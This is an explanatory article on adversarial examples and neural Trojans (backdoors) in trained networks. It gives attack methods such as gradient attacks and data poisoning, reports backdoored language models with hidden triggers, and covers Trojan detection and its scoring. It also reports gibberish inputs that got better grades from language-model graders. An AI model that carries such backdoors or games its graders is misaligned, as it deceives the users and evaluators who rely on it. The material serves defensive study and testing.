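# Adversarial Examples, Neural Trojans and the Testing of Trained Neural Networks

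## What are adversarial examples and neural Trojans?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a trained neural network gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. A neural Trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the network itself. It stays silent until the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or condition that the attacker picked beforehand. (Many papers say "backdoor" instead of "Trojan" and mean the same thing.)

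Attacks on road sign recognition show how adversarial examples differ from neural Trojans. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes an adversarial example in which researchers put black and white stickers on signs so that a network trained without tampering misread them. The researchers had to work out a sticker pattern that would fool the network. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) created a Trojan by training a network to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. They could choose almost any sticker because they trained the network to respond to it.

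Adversarial attacks on spam filters date from 2004 at the latest. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found adversarial examples in deep networks and coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Research on neural Trojans began four years later with *BadNets*. The word "Trojan" comes from computer security. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a Trojan program leaves the computer working well while it secretly serves the attacker.

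Developers mostly judge a network by its accuracy on test data, but a network can do very well on that data and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples or contain a neural Trojan.

### The network as a function

A trained network is a function f with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. In an image classifier, the input x is a list of pixel values and the output is a list of scores, one for each class. The label, written f(x), is the class with the highest score. The network computes the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds constants, and passes every result through a fixed nonlinear function. A language model does much the same with tokens (words or pieces of words), and its classes are the possible next tokens.

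Training sets the weights using examples with known answers and a loss, a number that is small when the correct class gets a high score and large when it gets a low one. The training procedure computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After many such steps, the developer saves the weights in a file called a checkpoint.

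The same calculus can be applied to the input x. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to x gives the direction in which to change each pixel slightly to increase the loss. Many methods for making adversarial examples start from this gradient.

To test the network, the developer holds back some labelled examples, called the held-out test set, and measures the fraction that f gets right. This fraction estimates how often f will be right on new inputs from the same source.

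### The two definitions

If f correctly gives an input x the label y, an adversarial example is an input x + δ such that the size of δ is at most ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how we measure the size of δ. One common choice is the largest change to any single pixel, so that ε = 8/255 lets each pixel move by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Another is Euclidean distance over all the pixels. Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest δ that would produce it.

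The definition assumes that a change within the budget doesn't change the correct answer. This is hardly controversial for pixel changes too small to see. The assumption is harder to satisfy for text, because replacing a word is never a tiny change and the attacker has to preserve the meaning of the sentence. A sticker on a stop sign isn't a small change to the pixels either, but it doesn't turn the sign into a speed limit sign.

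T(x) denotes the input x with the Trojan's trigger added. A Trojaned network must be about as accurate as a clean network on ordinary inputs and produce the attacker's target behaviour on T(x). Gu and colleagues make this precise for a buyer who has ordered a network from an untrusted trainer. The buyer tests the network on held-out data that the trainer has never seen and accepts it only if its accuracy is at least a\*. The attack succeeds if the network meets this threshold and gives every input with the trigger a different label from the one an honestly trained network would give.

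Both T and the target behaviour can take many forms. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists small patches, faint patterns spread over the whole image, everyday objects such as glasses, and slight geometric warps as triggers. The target may be one fixed class for all inputs or a different wrong class for each true class. For language models, it can be a whole style of answer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a detection programme at the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes models that answered the user's question correctly and then, if the trigger phrase was present, advertised an invented product. Some of TrojAI's image triggers worked on only one class or in only one part of the picture, so a tester could have applied the right trigger to the wrong class or in the wrong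 place and seen no effect.

### What each attacker needs

| | Adversarial example | Neural Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training, on a finished network | Before deployment: while others collect data, train the network or pass it on |
| What the attacker must control | The input, and some means of searching for δ | The training data, the training process or the weights; later, only whether the trigger appears |
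| Where the weakness comes from | Ordinary training; nobody intended it | The attacker put it there |
| The change to the input | The attacker usually computes a new one for each input | The attacker picks it once and reuses it |

The sources describe the second row differently. Vassilev and colleagues write that Trojan attacks are the only ones that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, write that the attacker has no control over the later stage. The disagreement is mostly about wording. Somebody has to put the trigger into the input, but doing so requires no queries to the network and no computation, so a Trojan can work instantly where the search for an adversarial example might take too long. Sometimes the attacker doesn't even have to supply the trigger. Reese and colleagues mention language models that turned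 malicious when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, a trigger that users would eventually have supplied themselves.

As for intent, Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". They also expected Trojans to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed. Their reasoning seems sound. A network is meant to detect features of the input and treat them specially, which is also how a Trojan works, so a general fix would not obviously remove it. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) may have made networks more vulnerable to Trojans. Good results against one attack therefore don't justify skipping the test for the other.

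Adversarial examples and Trojans can be hard to tell apart from a network's behaviour. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) distinguishes them partly by reuse, since an attacker usually crafts an adversarial change for one input, while a single trigger works on any input. But attackers can also compute "universal" perturbations, single patterns that fool a clean network on most images, and these behave much like triggers. A detector that finds a patch with a strong effect on the output may therefore have found either. The TrojAI organisers tried to make the two easier to distinguish by training their networks to resist adversarial examples, but they report that the confusion still affected the whole programme.

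### White-box and black-box access

How much an attacker can do depends on what they know. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights and any defence around it. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Some services return the full list of scores. Others return only the label, which makes finding an adversarial example harder, though Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box access covers the cases in between, such as knowing the network's design but not its weights.

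Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial system, but testers assume it because it is the worst case. An attacker who has the weights can also do anything that an outsider who can only query the model can do.

Testers, too, may have limited access to a network and its training data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) assumes that the defender has the weights and a small clean dataset similar to the training data, and much of the work on Trojan detection makes similar assumptions. The defender usually lacks the training data itself, since an organisation that downloads a network rarely sees how it was trained. A customer who only rents access over the internet can neither inspect the weights nor repair them.

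### Scoring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of attacked or triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. If a network assigns 970 of 1,000 triggered images to the target class, the rate is 97%. The count should exclude images that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, those images alone would give a network with no Trojan a success rate of about 10%. For a Trojan, the rate is only informative alongside the accuracy on clean inputs, because the attacker needs both to be high.

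Detectors need other measures. A Trojan detector takes a network and returns a score, and the user flags every network that scores above some cut-off. The false-positive rate is the share of clean networks that the detector wrongly flags (for detectors that screen inputs, the share of clean inputs). When Trojans are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If one network in 1,000 has a Trojan, and a detector catches 90% of Trojans with a false-positive rate of 5%, then out of 1,000 networks it will flag about 50 clean ones and, on average, 0.9 Trojaned ones.

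Lowering the cut-off catches more Trojans but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of Trojans caught against the false-positive rate as the cut-off changes, and ROC-AUC is the area under the curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen Trojaned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Suppose a detector gives two Trojaned networks scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a Trojaned network with a clean one, and the Trojaned network scores higher in three of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

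TrojAI's main score was originally cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. Reese and colleagues found that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities, or clipping them to avoid the worst penalties, when their detectors were often already right. The programme therefore switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the networks. However, a detector can rank networks well overall and still rank them badly among the highest scores, where errors matter most. If a tenth of clean networks score above every Trojaned network and the rest score below, the ROC-AUC is 0.9, but any cut-off that catches a Trojan also flags at least a tenth of the clean networks.

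### Why an accuracy test misses both

Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 clean test inputs. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of a perfect run would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. This is a decent guarantee for randomly chosen inputs of the same kind, but it doesn't cover inputs that an attacker selects.

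Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits, and the networks misread about 2% of the test images. They then computed changes to the test images that targeted a particular network. These changes averaged about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and they made that network misread every one. Random noise of the same average size left the error rate between 2.2% and 2.6%. Even when much heavier noise made the digits barely readable, the network still got 51% of them right.

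So random testing, even with noise added, tries the wrong inputs. If each of the 784 pixels in such an image can only stay the same or change by one brightness step up or down, the image already has about 10³⁷⁴ variants. Szegedy and colleagues suggested, as a possible explanation, that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, even though there is one close to virtually every test image. They acknowledged that they didn't know how often such inputs occur.

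An accuracy test misses Trojans because passing the buyer's accuracy check is one of the attacker's two goals. The Trojaned sign reader in *BadNets* lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. As Li and colleagues point out, checking a network on local data exposes cruder sabotage that only makes the network perform worse, but it helps little against Trojans. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) likewise assumes that the attacker distributes a language model with a Trojan that standard evaluation does not reveal.

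A sensible attacker also picks a trigger that is rare in normal use, but even a fairly careless choice would probably go unnoticed in testing. If the trigger appeared by accident in one of every 10,000 ordinary inputs, a test set of 10,000 inputs would have a 63% chance of containing it at least once. But a network with 98% accuracy already makes 200 mistakes on such a test, and one more would not stand out.

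Trying every possible trigger is impractical for a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible five-token triggers. Testing a million per second would take roughly a billion years, and the tester would have to know the trigger's length and recognise the target behaviour on sight. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible text inputs, together with subtler kinds of trigger, makes traditional detection methods infeasible for today's large language models.

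The figure of 3.4 × 10²² assumes blind guessing, but a model's output can reveal the trigger. In one TrojAI round, the trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Planting it had made the later words so likely that the model, given "mercury", would complete the phrase. A tester then only has to find the first token, which takes at most 32,000 tries, so the organisers had to find less obvious ways of making triggers.

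## How are adversarial examples made, and why do networks have them?

Szegedy and colleagues treated their search for the smallest δ as an optimisation problem, in which every pixel had to stay between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they minimised a combined quantity instead, where t is the wrong label they wanted:

c·|δ| + loss(x + δ, t)

The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. They tried different values of c until the network only just labelled the result t.

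The search succeeded on every image and every network tested, including AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs. It altered photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly so that AlexNet labelled them all as ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

This search was slow because each image needed its own optimisation run. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single gradient calculation is often enough to produce an adversarial example.

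"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. If each input can change by at most ε, the score rises most when every input changes by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so δ = ε·sign(w). With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score then rises by εmn.

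Suppose that a model has 10,000 inputs, that every weight is +0.05 or −0.05, and that each input changes by ε = 0.01. Each input then contributes 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the change in the score. An attack chooses the direction of each change so that all 10,000 contributions have the same sign, and the score moves by 5. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05. The attack is 100 times as strong as random noise of the same size. For n inputs this ratio is √n, so it grows with the number of inputs. If the score has to move by 1 to change the label, the attack moves it five times as far as necessary, while random noise will practically never move it far enough.

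A deep network isn't linear, but over a short enough distance its loss L is approximately linear:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ·∇L(x, y)

The gradient ∇L, taken with respect to the input, now takes the place of w. The best change is again the one that follows its sign:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker clips any pixel value outside the valid range, and the calculation takes about as much compute as one training step on one image.

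With ε = 0.25, the fast gradient sign method made a network for handwritten digits misread 89.4% of the test images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that single-step attacks caused error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for values of ε from 2 to 32. Allowing sixteen times as much change barely helped the attacker, presumably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide that far from it.

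### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, based their work on this method, projected gradient descent. (The attacker is climbing the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) It works as follows:

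1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest value allowed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

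xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

For example, a pixel with an original brightness of 100 and a budget of 8 can move anywhere from 92 to 108. With a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 reaches 108 after four steps if the gradient keeps pointing upwards, and the projection then holds it there. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the pixel's brightness falls again, which cannot happen with the one-step method.

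Mądry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a network they had adversarially trained. It labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under projected gradient descent with 7 iterations, and 45.8% with 20 iterations. Because the same network's accuracy depends on the attack used, later test suites such as AutoAttack combine several attacks.

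They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart but had nearly equal losses. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They could not rule out isolated points with much higher loss that gradient searches miss.

### Transfer between networks

All of these methods need gradients, so the attacker needs the weights of some network, but it doesn't have to be the target. An attacker can train a substitute, make adversarial examples for it, and send them to the target. Examples that also fool a second network are said to transfer.

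Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a digit dataset. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the adversarial examples made for the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. A network of a different design, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples. The weakness therefore can't just be an accident of one training run or one sample of data.

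How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the substitute. Examples made on an independently trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' robust network reduced the original's accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under direct attack. Examples made on a copy with only ordinary training reduced it to 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on unaltered inputs. A tester who picks a poor substitute could easily conclude, wrongly, that the target is safe.

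### Universal perturbations and patches

In a linear model, the best δ depends on the weights, not the input, so one pattern works for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Adding a single pattern to images of one digit and subtracting it from images of the other raised the error rate to 99%.

A universal perturbation is a single change, δ, that fools a deep network on many different images. The network's gradient differs from image to image, so the attacker looks for a δ that raises the average loss over a large sample of images, then adds it to new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that perturbations carry over between images, and argued that a perturbation's direction matters more than the exact point in input space where it starts.

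An adversarial patch concentrates the change in one area. In the example with 10,000 inputs, changing 100 of them by 1 each also moves the score by 5. The patch is plainly visible, but an attacker can print it and put it on an object, as with the stickers on road signs. Attackers don't control the lighting or the camera's distance and angle, so they usually optimise the patch over many views and keep a design that works in most of them.

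### Local linearity

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) review the main theories of why ordinary training produces these weaknesses and report that the field has reached no consensus.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train, but many small changes to the input can then add up, as in the worked example. When the team moved an image steadily along the gradient's sign, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. This counts against the earlier suggestion that adversarial examples occupy tiny, scattered pockets. The team also tested a network whose units respond only near particular learned points. It still misread 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but with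 an average confidence of 1.2%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and their slope changes at the borders between regions. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In the tests, they lay in different regions, and the networks were less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion may be too strong, since a slope can change many times and still point mostly the same way. But curvature clearly matters. Salvatore and colleagues point out that linearity alone doesn't explain why attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one.

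Linearity also does not explain why training produces such vulnerable weights. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the boundary between classes can tilt so that it lies close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. The tilt therefore barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images, but it lets an attacker move an image across the boundary with a small change.

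The predicted effect of input size has held up better. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) compared the same kinds of image at different resolutions. On one dataset, attacks at a resolution of 400 needed about one-fifteenth of the average squared change per pixel that they needed at 64. The study does not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the design of the networks.

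### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the network has learned something true about the data. The paper defines a feature as any function g that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has changed each x within the budget to make y·g(x) as small as possible. A faint texture that usually accompanies one class, for example, can be useful without being robust. Training rewards accuracy alone, so the network uses non-robust features along with robust ones.

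To test this, they built a training set in which only the fragile features matched the labels. For each CIFAR-10 image they picked a random class t, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as t, and gave it the label t. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "truck". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the new network got 87.9% right.

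In a second version, the new label depended on the old one, so that all dogs might become cats. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. It's hard to see how this could happen unless the perturbations contained real information about the classes. That would also explain transfer, since separate networks would learn many of the same fragile features.

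Later work has confirmed the experiment but narrowed the conclusion. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated it on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then separated examples that exploit shared features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of a single network. For each network they trained four more copies from different random starting weights, and counted an example as a bug if it hardly affected the copies. With a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful examples were bugs by their loosest threshold. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. This drop shows only that the attack stops using bugs once it can manipulate features, not that the bugs disappear.

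The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Crawford and colleagues tried a training method that favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 to 27.8%, but the change needed to manipulate features stayed at about 0.013 per pixel. Adversarial training raised the change needed to 0.051.

It is also unclear how far the fragile features belong to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that fragile features taken from ordinary classifiers were largely useless to networks that learn without labels, so they may be shortcuts that suit training with labels.

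Ilyas and colleagues also filtered the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, and reported that ordinary training on these images gave a fairly robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks of size 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. The network had apparently learned fragile features again from the filtered images, so removing these features from the data is evidently not enough to make a network robust.

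### Too little training data

Another theory is that networks see too few examples to learn a robust rule. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Schmidt and colleagues about a simplified problem in which each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. In that problem, robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, and the number needed grows at least as fast as √d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55. Real images aren't Gaussian clouds, so the theorem doesn't predict how much data a real network needs.

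Adding artificial images from a generative model to adversarial training makes networks more robust, which supports the idea in practice. The idea is also compatible with the relabelling experiment, which is sometimes taken as evidence against it. The experiment shows that fragile features work on new images and so can't be flukes of a small sample, but the theorem is about how much data it takes to learn a robust alternative.

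But data can't be the only limit. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against projected gradient descent, some gave every image the same label, even though they could learn the task from clean images. Larger networks did much better with the same data.

### Geometry and crowded representations

Salvatore and colleagues propose another explanation, based on the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They estimate that for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network this set varies in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 10. A set that fills nearly the whole space comes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, though even the best had about 250.

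The correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems, because of how the sets were sampled. Sampling started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident. A small change to the noise is enough to make a fragile network confident, so its samples stay close to noise, which varies in every direction. The short distances could therefore explain the high dimension, rather than result from it.

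In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) study superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This happens often, and it means the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles, so changing one concept can affect the readings of others. If three concepts share a plane at angles of 120°, for instance, raising one by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. An attacker can combine many such side effects to create an adversarial example.

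In small artificial networks with enough dimensions for every class, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Networks that had to compress their classes into fewer dimensions were vulnerable, and attacks transferred between them more often when the networks arranged their concepts similarly. The transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

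The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. When ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions just before the output, the interference between classes predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and a standard image network that also point to superposition as a cause, and raises the possibility that it is the main one. The 0.16 correlation makes that doubtful for the final layer, although superposition in earlier layers could still matter.

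### Language and multimodal models

Gradient attacks work almost unchanged on models that accept both images and text, because the attacker can still change the pixels by small amounts. The attacker replaces the loss for a class label with the loss for a written answer and adjusts the image accordingly. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies projected gradient descent to the image inputs of openly available models.

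Salvatore and colleagues also studied CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Real photographs score about 0.3 against a simple caption such as "an image of a cat". They followed the gradient from random noise and found images that scored at least 0.6 against similar captions but still looked like noise to a person. The same procedure worked for a caption of random letters. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews much the same explanations as for image classifiers, and investigates another possible source, directions that a layer inside the model almost completely suppresses.

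Text is harder to attack with gradients because an attacker can't change a token slightly, as they can a pixel. But the model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the attacker can use the gradient with respect to those numbers to pick promising replacements, then run the model to see which ones work. The budget becomes a limit on how many tokens the attacker may change.

If the attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning, the result may be gibberish. Salvatore and colleagues think there are probably exponentially many nonsense sequences that would make a language model predict any given next token. They haven't measured this, but they cite a 2024 study by Yamamura and Ganguli that used such sequences to get better grades from language models acting as graders.

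## How does a Trojan get into a network?

An attacker can plant a Trojan by altering the training data, taking control of the training, retraining a finished network, or editing its weights directly. The attacker can also leave the weights alone and tamper with the code or hardware that runs the network.

These routes need very different amounts of access. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) studies an attacker who can only add a few examples to the training data. A company that trains a network for a customer controls everything except the customer's final test.

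### Poisoned training data

The attacker in *BadNets* has full control of training, but the customer has usually chosen the architecture (the number, type and arrangement of the layers). The attacker therefore can't use the obvious design, which adds a second network to watch for the trigger and overrule the first, and has to train one network to both do the customer's task and respond to the trigger.

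Gu and colleagues inserted a Trojan by poisoning the training data. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the target label, and put them in the training set. They then trained the network on the originals and the copies together. To get a low loss on both, the network had to learn the real task and also learn to respond to the trigger.

The first test of this attack used handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is dark in every clean image, and a separate network was trained for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the target label. Attacks on this dataset still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training data. A larger share made the trigger more reliable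 but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images.

Gu and colleagues trained the traffic sign networks on 8,612 photographs of American signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They trained a separate network for each of three triggers, all about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limit signs |
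|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The yellow square and the flower barely changed overall accuracy, but the bomb lowered it by 2.9 points. All three networks also became 3.6 to 12 points less accurate on real speed limit signs, which hardly shows in the averages. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed this, but only by comparing the results with those of a network without a Trojan.

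The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and took a single photograph, which the network classified as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. In another version of the attack, the yellow square made the network give any sign a random wrong label, and accuracy on signs with the square fell to 1.3%. The network without the Trojan still classified 82.0% of such signs correctly, so the square hides very little of the sign.

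The team found three groups of neurons in this last network that responded only when the trigger was present, all in the last layer that extracts visual features. They kept the feature-extracting layers and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer might do to adapt a downloaded network. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. In a network adapted from one without the Trojan, adding the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. Amplifying the trigger neurons' inputs 20-fold before retraining reduced accuracy with the trigger to 45.1%, but also reduced clean accuracy to 68.3%. The Trojan therefore survived retraining in a weaker form, though the test was lenient because the retraining never changed the layers that detect the trigger.

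### Buying a trained network

*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) gives the example of a company that buys a finished face recognition network for an access control system. The vendor has trained the network to mistake a spy's face for that of someone with access. The company has no picture of the spy, so its tests never activate the Trojan.

Their experiment used handwritten digits again, but the trigger was a whole class of unusual inputs, the digit 4 in printed computer fonts. They added 864 such images to 60,000 handwritten ones and trained ten networks, each with a different target label. On average, 99.2% of new printed 4s got the target label. Accuracy on handwriting was 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a clean network. (For one of the ten networks the target label was 4, which a clean network would presumably have given anyway.)

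They tested three remedies. One screens inputs before they reach the network. For each digit, a simple classifier learns to tell that digit from the other nine, and the system rejects any image that none of the ten classifiers accepts. With decision trees as the classifiers, the system caught 99.8% of the printed 4s but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate images. With support vector machines, it caught 72.6% of the printed 4s and rejected 13.4% of legitimate images.

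A buyer who can change the weights can instead keep training the network on clean data, hoping to overwrite the Trojan. After retraining on 12,000 labelled images, a fifth of the original number, only 5.9% of printed 4s still activated it. Accuracy on handwriting fell by about 2 points.

The remaining remedy, which works even when the buyer has no access to the weights, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow layer. An autoencoder trained only on handwriting reproduces handwriting well but distorts other images. Passing every image through it first disabled 90.2% of the triggers and lowered accuracy by 2.36 points.

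Screening and redrawing both depend on the trigger looking different from legitimate data. Printed digits look different, but a handwritten digit with one bright pixel in the corner looks almost normal, so these methods would probably do worse against it.

### Editing the weights, code or hardware

An attacker who has a finished network doesn't need its training data to insert a Trojan. Reese and colleagues describe an early attack that worked backwards from the network to create substitute data, then used that data to train the network to respond to a trigger. They also warn that someone could download a popular public model, train a Trojan into it and upload it again under a similar name.

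Editing a model's weights directly takes far less data than retraining it. Some layers of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table, where the pattern for a subject retrieves facts about it. Model-editing methods change one such association and leave the others nearly intact. The BadEdit attack used this approach to link a rare word to an output the attacker chose. According to Reese and colleagues, it needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often reached a success rate near 100%, and barely affected performance on clean inputs. The models they tested had 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

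In 2023, Mithril Security edited a 6-billion-weight model so that it stated a particular falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The model still performed normally on standard benchmarks, as *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) recounts. *Lazare, veni foras* itself reports that editing dormant neurons can plant a Trojan without any poisoned training data.

A Trojan can also be part of the architecture, for instance in a modified version of a standard component. TrojAI left these Trojans out because a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design and question any difference. Jin and colleagues add that a Trojan can be hidden in the hardware or in the software libraries that run networks, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. The checkpoint may then be clean, in which case a test that receives only the checkpoint cannot detect the Trojan.

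One early design combined weights and code. In 2013, four years before *BadNets*, Geigel trained a network to output an encoded attack program when given a trigger sequence. Jin and colleagues point out that the attack works only if the network runs as part of a larger program.

### Subtler triggers

Anyone who looks through the training data may notice a stop sign labeled "speed limit". *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found that inspecting as few as 300 images could expose about 20 poisoned ones with wrong labels. An attacker could avoid this by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. But the network can classify those images by their normal features, so it is unlikely to learn the trigger. The paper therefore alters the images slightly to make them harder to classify by those features, which makes the trigger the more useful clue.

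The TrojAI organisers also used correct labels when they planted Trojans in detectors of malicious PDF files. They put the trigger only in harmless files, so that the detector would learn to treat it as a sign of safety.

Other attackers have made the trigger itself less conspicuous. They can blend a pattern into the picture at low opacity, or change only the gradual variations in brightness across it, which people hardly notice. TrojAI's organisers also used colour filters, such as a sepia tone over the whole image. These filters are visible, but they are harder to detect with the many methods that look for a small patch.

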